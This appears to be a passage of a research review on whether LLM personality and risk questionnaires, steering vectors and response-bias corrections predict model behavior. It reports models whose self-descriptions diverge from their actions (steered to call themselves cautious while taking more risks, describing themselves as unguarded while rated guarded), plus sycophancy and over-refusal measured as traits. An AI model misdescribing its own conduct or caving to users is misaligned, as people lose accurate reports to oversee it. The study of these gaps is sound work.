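In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on whether steering changes more than a model's self-description. They added the same vectors to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B while each model answered questionnaires and, separately, while it made choices in two games.

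One questionnaire was the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which has no items that mention risk. The researchers combined its five scores into a risk-taking profile found in studies of people, with high extraversion and openness and low neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The other was DOSPERT, in which respondents rate how likely they are to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horse races.

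In the Columbia Card Task, the model is given the number of loss cards among 32 face-down cards and chooses how many to turn over. Each safe card earns points, but a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model chooses how many times to pump a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point.

Kocielnik and colleagues made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families:

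- Task instructions contrast text that tells the model to take risks in the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", with text that tells it to be cautious.
- Own choices contrast game rounds in which the model itself chose many cards or pumps with rounds in which it chose few, without any descriptive text.
- Risk descriptions contrast a person who takes risks, for example by skydiving, with one who avoids them.
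- Personality descriptions contrast the Big Five profile of risk-takers with its opposite and never mention risk.

To make steering strengths comparable, the researchers set one unit of α to one standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along the vector. They measured the difference between steering toward risk and away from it. As a control, they did the same with eight random vectors per model, at the same layers and strength. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the control results, and counted an effect as clear if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from that mean in the intended direction.

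| Source of the vector | Median effect on the games | Median effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five Inventory, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from the two kinds of description clearly affected the questionnaires in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not clearly affect the games in any of 40 combinations. Vectors made from the model's own choices clearly affected the games in all 16 combinations but hardly changed the questionnaire results. A vector made from one game kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other, so it changed how many cards or pumps the model chose without producing a general preference for risk.

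Vectors made from task instructions changed both questionnaire answers and behavior in the games, but much of their effect on the games had little to do with risk. A vector made from "Always turn over many cards" and its opposite changed behavior in the card game about one and a half times as much as one made from an instruction to take maximum risks. The researchers removed the parts each vector shared with 12 such surface directions, which covered large quantities, answer formats and endorsement of questionnaire items. The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on the games, compared with 74% for the own-choice vectors. In a separate test at strengths from 0.5 to 8, the cleaned task-instruction vectors never had a clear effect on the games, although they kept about 60% of their effect on the questionnaires.

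Stronger steering did not close the gap between descriptions and behavior. Over the same range of strengths, the average effect of the description vectors on the games stayed within the range of the random vectors. The gap also appeared when the researchers put the texts into the prompt instead of steering. The models then moved about 11 times as far as at α = 1, but the descriptions still affected mainly the questionnaires.

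The researchers could also shift a model's questionnaire answers and its choices in games in opposite directions, so that it could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. When they added an own-choice vector to a description vector, both outcomes moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the description vector, the outcomes moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model.

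These results cover one disposition, four fairly small models and single decisions. Risk questionnaires and risk games also agree only weakly in people, so the games may not measure the disposition that the descriptions refer to. That would weaken the conclusion that description vectors do not change behavior. The size of the DOSPERT effects is less certain than the other results, because the random vectors poorly predicted how easily each model's DOSPERT answers moved.

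### Which vector can supply the known answer

If a researcher uses a description vector to steer a model to several levels of risk-taking, with the calibrated strengths as targets, the questionnaire scores would probably follow the targets. Like a persona test, this test could then show whether a correction preserves differences in how the model describes itself, but it would not show that the scores reflect how the model acts.

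The test would also not fully escape the circularity of persona prompts, because the researcher still uses the description to make the vector, even though it is no longer in the prompt. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the wording of their source texts with the questionnaire items. Their personality phrases overlapped with the Big Five Inventory about as much as a control text made from the inventory's own items did, though their risk descriptions overlapped less with the items they were tested on.

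With an own-choice vector, the behavior would be known but the questionnaire scores would hardly change. Neither the raw nor the corrected scores would follow the targets, as in the fine-tuned models that couldn't report their preferences. This mismatch would not be evidence against the correction.

Adding the two vectors together would shift both the questionnaire scores and the behavior, but only because the researcher had put in each change separately. A correction that then recovered the targets would only confirm the mixture the researcher had chosen. Reversing one vector would make the questionnaire scores fall as the model took more risks, even with perfect scoring.

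The most convincing induction would be a single vector that changes self-description and several kinds of behavior, and still does so after surface directions are removed. None of the nine methods produced one. Ma and colleagues' score for the default model has a related problem. The score is a position on a line derived from a model's responses under trait prompts, and in the risk study a vector made in much the same way changed questionnaire answers but not behavior in games. The score may therefore describe how the model talks about itself or writes in character, and its behavior would need a separate check.

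### When the vector moves the answer scale

A vector can also raise a score by making the model prefer certain answers. Kocielnik and colleagues made one vector from the instructions "Always choose a large number" and "Always choose a small number", using neutral questions such as how many copies to print. Such vectors changed the risk score on the Big Five Inventory by 0.11 to 0.29, while vectors meant to change risk-taking changed it by 0.15 to 0.44. A vector made by answering the inventory's own items with 5 instead of 1 changed the score by 0.56, more than any of the vectors meant to change risk-taking.

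The inventory's reverse-keyed items do not fully prevent this, because their share varies by trait. Openness has eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones. If a vector raised the answer to every item by one unit, openness would rise by 0.6, extraversion and neuroticism by 0.25 each, and conscientiousness and agreeableness by about 0.11 each. The risk score adds openness and extraversion and subtracts the other three, so it would rise by 0.38 without any change in the trait. DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items, so none of the shift would cancel.

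In a recovery test, this bias grows with α, so a correction that removes it can look harmful. The same can happen after fine-tuning. The balanced-key estimator would detect the bias, but it can't distinguish a model that tends to agree from one that prefers large numbers. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to swap the labels, so that 1 means "very accurate" and 5 means "very inaccurate".

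The table shows how the chosen number changes under steering if the vector has only one of three effects.

| Item and labels | More neurotic | More inclined to agree | Prefers large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I worry about things", 5 = very accurate | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| "I keep my cool", 5 = very accurate | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| "I worry about things", 1 = very accurate | Falls | Falls | Rises |
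| "I keep my cool", 1 = very accurate | Rises | Falls | Rises |

If the effects simply add up, the four changes separate them. Call the changes d₁ to d₄, from the top row to the bottom:

- trait effect = (d₁ − d₂ − d₃ + d₄)/4
- agreement effect = (d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄)/4
- number effect = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)/4

Suppose steering changes the average answers by 1.0, 0, −0.4 and 0.6. The trait effect is then 0.5, the agreement effect 0.2 and the number effect 0.3. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and the usual labels would show a rise of 1.0, twice the real change in the trait.

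Swapping the labels may lead a model to misread the scale, which would make the trait effect look too small, so the researcher should first check that the default model can use the swapped scale. Listing the options in a different order would show whether the model prefers large numbers or late positions. Like the balanced-key estimator, swapping the labels can't separate the trait from socially desirable responding.

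Random vectors are also a useful control at high steering strengths. At α = 8, they shifted the questionnaire answers five to nine times as much as at α = 1. A large shift at that strength is therefore weak evidence of the trait unless it is much larger than the shift from a random vector.

If the check finds a preference for numbers, the researcher can remove that part of the vector. In the earlier example, where v was (0.6, 0.8), removing a large-number direction of (1, 0) would leave (0, 0.8). Kocielnik and colleagues did this with all 12 surface directions, and the vectors that had shifted questionnaire answers kept 64–66% of their effect. So about a third of the original effect depended on the surface directions. Some of that third may still have reflected the trait, because agreeing with an item about risk is hard to separate from having a taste for risk.

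A vector that changes only how the model uses the scale, such as a "large number" vector, could also give a real language model the varying amounts of bias that a recovery test needs. The researcher would set the trait with a persona, add the number vector at several strengths, and check whether the corrected scores stay near the target as the bias grows. The researcher would need to measure the bias at each strength with the swapped labels, because α does not measure the level of either the bias or the trait.

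## Whether scores predict behavior outside the questionnaire

A recovery test compares scores with induced trait levels, but most people who give questionnaires to models want to know how the model will behave when it isn't asked to describe itself. For them, a correction is worth using if corrected scores predict independent behavior better than raw scores do. To be independent, the behavior should come from a separate conversation and be scored without using the questionnaire's items or rating scale.

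### Two correlations with one behavior

Suppose five models complete a risk-taking questionnaire with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items. In separate conversations, they play the Columbia Card Task, where turning over more cards means taking more risk. On every item, models A and E give answers that are half a point too high, B and D give answers that are half a point too low, and C has no bias. With this mix of items, the bias shifts the raw score by 0.3 points, and the balanced-key correction removes the shift exactly.

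| Model | Corrected score | Raw score | Cards, if the game is free of the lean | Cards, if the game shares the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 3.1 | 9 | 13 |
| B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 11 | 7 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 13 | 13 |
| D | 3.1 | 2.8 | 12 | 8 |
| E | 3.2 | 3.5 | 15 | 19 |

If the number of cards depends only on risk-taking and chance, it correlates at 0.92 with the corrected scores and at 0.53 with the raw scores, so the correction passes.

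The last column adds a bias that affects both the questionnaire and the game. Both require the model to answer with a number, so a model that leans toward high numbers on the questionnaire may also name more cards. If a half-point lean adds or removes four cards, the raw scores correlate with behavior at 0.98 and the corrected scores at only 0.43. The trait levels and the correction are unchanged, but the correction now seems to do harm because the raw scores contain a bias that also affects play. This is a realistic worry because, in the steering experiments, pushing a model toward many cards changed its play more than pushing it toward risk did.

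### The precedent in research on people

Psychologists have long argued about this test, mostly over scales meant to detect faking. The well-known K correction on the MMPI, for example, adds part of a respondent's score on a defensiveness scale to several clinical scales, on the assumption that defensive people understate their symptoms. In *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance* (2010), Robert McGrath and colleagues looked for studies that had checked whether such indicators improve prediction in real settings.

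An indicator of faking could help in two ways. If part of a questionnaire score reflects faking, adjusting for the indicator should leave a score that predicts behavior better. Alternatively, the questionnaire might predict well for respondents with low indicator scores and badly for those with high ones, so a psychologist could use the indicator to decide whose answers to distrust.

According to *Response bias* (2010), a post on a forensic psychology blog, McGrath and colleagues screened about 4,000 candidate studies, and only 41 qualified. These covered personality assessment, workplace testing, emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic settings. The first two areas had enough studies to conclude that support for the bias indicators was weak, but the other three had too few to conclude anything. The reviewers also noted some evidence that random or careless answering distorts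 results, but it came from a small set of studies.

They suggested that the indicators may have performed poorly because they are bad at detecting bias, because the outcomes used to judge them are inadequate, or because the share of people who distort their answers is too extreme, for instance so low that there is little to correct. *Response bias* adds that students whom a researcher tells to fake may not behave like people with their own subtler motives, which matters for experiments that use fake-good instructions. Indicators that don't work have also done harm by screening out qualified job candidates from minority groups at a higher rate.

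Leslie Morey disputes the conclusion in *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*. He argues that field studies like those the review relied on have limitations, but still show that questionnaires predict differently depending on the indicator. His first point is fair, because few respondents have extreme values on both measures, which makes such differences hard to detect in field data. Morey also wrote the inventory whose indicators he defends.

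Later work has mostly strengthened doubts about social desirability scales, which work like the lie scale described earlier and contain statements such as "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught". *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) compared scores on these scales with behavior in economic games, such as dividing money between oneself and a stranger. High scorers should be less generous than others if the scales detect people who exaggerate their virtue, and more generous if the scales measure real virtue. Across 41 samples with 8,980 people, the correlation between scores and generosity was close to zero. Correcting a score with such a scale may therefore add little except noise.

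Connelly and Chang, in *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style*, start from the observation that social desirability scales have generally failed to make personality measures more valid. Lanz and colleagues report that the scales reflect response style, but real traits even more. Paunonen and LeBel (2012) used simulation in *Socially desirable responding and its elusive effects* because earlier studies had disagreed on whether desirable responding does much damage to prediction.

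This precedent concerns indicators of faking, not balanced keys or forced choice. One proposed explanation, that bias in people's answers may often be too small for its removal to matter, doesn't carry over well to models. If about 12% of the variation in forward-keyed averages comes from agreement bias, roughly what Meyer and colleagues estimate for people, the trait accounts for 88%, and the averages correlate with the trait at √0.88 = 0.94. A trait that predicts some behavior at 0.50 will then appear to predict it at 0.47. For models, where about 85% of the variation comes from bias, the correlation with the trait is √0.15 = 0.39, and the same prediction falls to 0.19. If models' trait levels do predict behavior, a correction could recover more than half of the lost prediction in models, even though it would be almost pointless in people.

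### Broad traits and what models do

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o, with the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire. The models also did four tasks that psychologists use with people: the card game, a word-association test for social bias, a set of factual questions on which the model stated its confidence twice, and a sycophancy test. In the sycophancy test, the model resolved a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

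For each model, the researchers checked whether traits were related to behavior in the direction expected from human studies. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models looked somewhat better, with 64% of associations in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

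This part of the experiment was hard for any questionnaire to pass because the researchers analyzed repeated runs of one model, which differed in temperature, random seed and the wording of a default system prompt. If a model has one stable trait level, its questionnaire scores and its card game results vary between runs mostly by noise, so the scores could predict little about the results.

The persona experiment avoids the problem by changing the trait deliberately. It tested agreeable personas on sycophancy and self-regulated personas on the card game, each in three prompting styles. It then used regression to measure how well a score predicted whether a run had used the persona. A coefficient near zero means the score does not help with this prediction.

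| Persona | Coefficient for the self-reported trait | Coefficient for the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The contrast between the two columns is large, though they aren't strictly comparable because the first regression used six traits at once and the second used one behavior. The agreeable persona's effect on sycophancy was statistically significant in some prompting styles but not in others, and the self-regulated persona's effect on risk was never significant.

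Scores can recover an induced trait very well even if the persona doesn't change behavior outside the questionnaire. In that case, neither raw nor corrected scores will predict behavior, and the failure is no evidence about the correction. The test also needs a behavior that reflects the trait. Sycophancy may be a poor sign of agreeableness, because an agreeable character can be warm and still hold to its view on a moral dilemma. Personas seem to affect prose written in character, such as the status updates that Serapio-García and colleagues collected, more readily than they affect decisions.

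### Questions about one specific behavior

In people, a Big Five trait rarely correlates with a specific behavior above about 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behavior. This theory holds that a person's attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intention, which leads to the act. The questionnaire's items name the act and the setting. For example, the model rates whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

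The researchers tested 11 models on the four kinds of task from the earlier study. They ran each model 54 times, varying the temperature, seed and system prompt. Half the runs used one version of the questionnaire and half used its mirror image. For the card game, for example, one version was about avoiding losses and the other about seeking gains. At first the researchers put the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, without telling the model to be consistent.

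Big Five scores barely predicted behavior. On honesty, sycophancy and the card game, even the best trait correlated with behavior at only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction. The specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the same three tasks.

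The next two experiments were less encouraging. In one, the model answered the questionnaire and did the task in separate conversations. In the other, the researchers also gave it one of 30 personas, chosen to differ in background, occupation and personality.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Consistency of the behavior between the two kinds of session |
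|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (calibrated confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

The average of 0.40 leaves out the implicit bias task. With all four tasks included, the average is 0.25. On the implicit bias task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues chose this task as a control, reasoning that people can't easily govern such associations by intention, and they count the negative correlation as support for the theory. A user who trusted the models' stated intentions would still be misled.

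Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku went from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Personas did not produce a correlation in any model that lacked one without them. They made self-reports more consistent between sessions in 75% of model-task combinations, but these gains did not extend to behavior. The personas had no target trait levels, so this did not test whether scores recover known traits.

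The last column of the table helps explain the collapse on sycophancy. The models described their sycophancy fairly consistently in both kinds of session (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behavior in one kind was unrelated to that in the other. When the questionnaire was in the conversation, it evidently influenced what the model did next. A model that has just evaluated a policy of deferring to others tends to adopt it.

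The same influence would distort a comparison of raw and corrected scores. A model that agreed with "I intend to turn over many cards" only out of a habit of agreeing still has that answer in its context when the game starts, and may play to match. If it does, the raw score, which includes the effect of the habit, would predict its play better than the corrected score, which removes it. Running the questionnaire and the game in separate conversations prevents this.

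One robustness check comes close to testing a correction. The researchers subtracted a model's scores under one version of the questionnaire from its scores under the mirror version, which cancels any constant lean toward high or low numbers, much as subtracting reverse-keyed from forward-keyed averages does. The relationships for honesty and implicit bias best withstood the stricter checks, and a small group of models accounted for them. For honesty, the two versions weren't true opposites, so the subtraction didn't work cleanly. The check tested whether the main findings held, not whether removing response style improves prediction.

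### Questionnaires written for models

The poor predictions could still be due to human vocabulary, since "worries a lot" may not describe anything in which language models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about behavior that does vary among models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five consistent groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

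To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests that allowed these tendencies but didn't ask for them. A sample of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all of them. The human and model ratings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. The tested models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the other models, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

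Unreliable ratings can't explain most of the gap. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at up to √0.62 = 0.79, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40. This is respectable given that its ratings had a reliability of 0.31 and so a ceiling of about 0.56, although with 25 models the confidence interval included zero. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), and seems instead to track what readers perceive as unnecessary elaboration. Contreras adjusted the correlations for unreliability, but this doesn't correct for response bias. It scales up the correlations of raw and corrected scores by similar factors and can't change which scores predict better if the two are equally reliable.

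Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness, a broad factor covering what a good assistant does, correlated more strongly with model judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), without adjustment for the number of tests. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. A plausible reason is that the judges and the models share an idea of a good assistant that people only partly share. If so, a correction validated against model judges could seem to improve prediction when it has only moved the scores toward this shared idea. The same concern applies to manipulation checks, since many of the checks on personas, fine-tuned models and steered models rely on ratings by other models.

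Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, instead built their behavioral test from questionnaire statements. They rewrote 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as tendencies in giving advice. "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person should try to see the other side. From these they generated 2,262 situations with two possible actions, one in line with the statement and one against it, and had people check each situation. A user might ask whether to confront a colleague now or let the matter go. Each of 25 models rated its agreement with the statements and also gave free-form advice 20 times per situation. Another model then matched each answer to one of the two actions.

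The comparison with self-reports used only situations in which fewer than 70% of human raters chose the same action, since a model might recommend something out of character if it was obviously right. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The midpoint of a rating scale is not equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, so this mismatch alone proves little. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict how they ranked against one another in behavior, which is more telling.

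The models' advice also varied little. Even when people were evenly split, a single model gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average, and models from different developers agreed at least 83% of the time. Differences this small between models are harder to predict from any score, corrected or not.

### Habits that a model can partly report

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more support for the self-reports in *AgentHabit*, a study of everyday work habits. They had 18 models work as agents on 86 open-ended tasks, such as planning a trip, with a simulated user who could answer questions and request changes. They described the behavior on 23 dimensions, each with a few possible labels. One dimension, for instance, was whether an agent asks the user questions only before its first answer, only afterward, at both points or never. A model's observed habit on each dimension was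 its most common label.

The models' self-reports of their typical behavior matched their observed habits on roughly half of the dimensions. On a dimension with four labels, random guessing would match a quarter of the time, so the self-reports do seem to contain some information about the models' habits. Song and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't replace observation, which is right for a user who wants a specific answer about one model.

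The reports concern specific, visible conduct and don't use a rating scale, so a tendency to pick high numbers can't affect a model's choice between "before" and "after". The model could still be biased toward the label that sounds most considerate. A correction for these reports would have to address this desirability bias, and the 23 dimensions of observed behavior would be a good standard for judging the correction.

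### Why the predictions are weak

Some of the failures are expected because the human effect is itself small, with a correlation of 0.20. With 54 runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so a test on a single model would usually miss an effect of that size. Pooling 11 models helps, but for neuroticism and the card game the pooled interval still ran from −0.10 to 0.15, so the correlation could be 0.10. Single acts are also noisy, and averaging many of them makes a trait easier to detect. If a trait correlates with each act at 0.20 and the acts correlate with one another at 0.10, the trait correlates with the average of 20 acts at 0.20 × √20/√(1 + 19 × 0.10), or about 0.53.

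But weak traits and noisy acts can't fully explain the poor prediction. Contreras averaged ratings over 20 requests, and Taubenfeld and colleagues over hundreds of situations, yet scores still predicted behavior poorly. Both also asked about the kind of behavior they observed rather than broad personality.

Another possibility is that models have no stable dispositions to report. This seems true of only some behavior. In the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, sycophancy didn't carry over between the two kinds of session at all, so a questionnaire given in one could not have predicted it in the other. Implicit bias carried over almost perfectly. Agents' work habits are also stable. Song and colleagues built profiles of the same models from non-overlapping sets of tasks, and the profiles still distinguished the models. Prompts shifted some of these habits easily and barely affected others,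 and fine-tuning on another model's work left most of a model's profile in place. A researcher who induces a trait therefore can't assume that every related behavior will change with it.

Where behavior is stable and self-reports still miss it, as with guardedness, the model's self-description more likely has a different source than its behavior. Contreras suggests that the last stages of training teach models to present themselves as careful assistants without making them behave that way. Several results described earlier fit this explanation. Steering with descriptions of risk-takers changed questionnaire answers but not behavior in games, and rankings from questionnaires agreed poorly with rankings from the probabilities of generating realistic responses. However, the fine-tuning experiments show that self-reports can reflect behavior, since some models could partly report preferences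 they had learned only from choices.

Of the possible explanations, a correction study most needs to rule out response bias in the behavioral tasks, because it can make a good correction look bad, as in the card-game example. The model answers with a number in the card game, chooses between options in the sycophancy test, and rates itself in the confidence task. The instructions in the advice study required it to commit to one action. Scoring can also distort the results. In Contreras's data, model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A researcher can reduce these problems by shuffling options, by measuring behavior in a form unlike the questionnaire's, and by having people rate at least part of it.

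### Raw and corrected scores on the same behavior

None of these researchers set out to test whether correcting for response bias makes a model's scores better predictors of its behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues use a corrected form of the analysis as a check, while the others correlate only one set of scores with behavior. The corrections come from studies that judged them in other ways. Okada and colleagues, for example, judged theirs by recovery. The closest result comes from a study of human students, in which Nieto and colleagues found little difference between corrected and uncorrected scores as predictors of grades.

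Contreras has released all the answers and ratings, which provide some of the data for a first attempt. About half of the 240 rating-scale items were reverse-keyed. For any of the five factors that kept enough forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a researcher could apply the balanced-key formula and compare the raw and corrected scores with the human ratings. The two scores will hardly differ where the items are almost evenly balanced, but a researcher could create a larger difference by calculating the raw score from only the forward-keyed items.

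The main obstacle to showing that corrected scores predict behavior better than raw scores is the small number of models. Suppose that raw scores correlate with behavior at 0.10, corrected scores at 0.40, and the two sets of scores with each other at 0.50. With 25 models, the standard test for two correlations that share a variable gives z = 1.5, short of the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. A researcher would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large improvement. Many of those models would be closely related versions from the same developers, so the effective sample size would be smaller.

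Induced respondents take fewer resources to produce, because one model with 80 personas or steering strengths provides 80 respondents. The researcher can also inject the bias at known strengths. But the induction has to change behavior, and the agreeable and self-regulated personas largely did not. Training on choices does change behavior, but it takes far more resources.

Model size also complicates comparisons across many different models. In the data of Meyer and colleagues, the proprietary models had smaller response biases than most open ones, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found that small models' advice matched a human consensus much less often than large models' advice did. Raw scores might therefore predict behavior simply because weaker models tend to have stronger biases. Corrected scores would then predict behavior less well, even though they measured the trait better. A researcher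 can check for this by comparing models of similar ability, or by testing whether the raw scores predict behavior unrelated to the trait.
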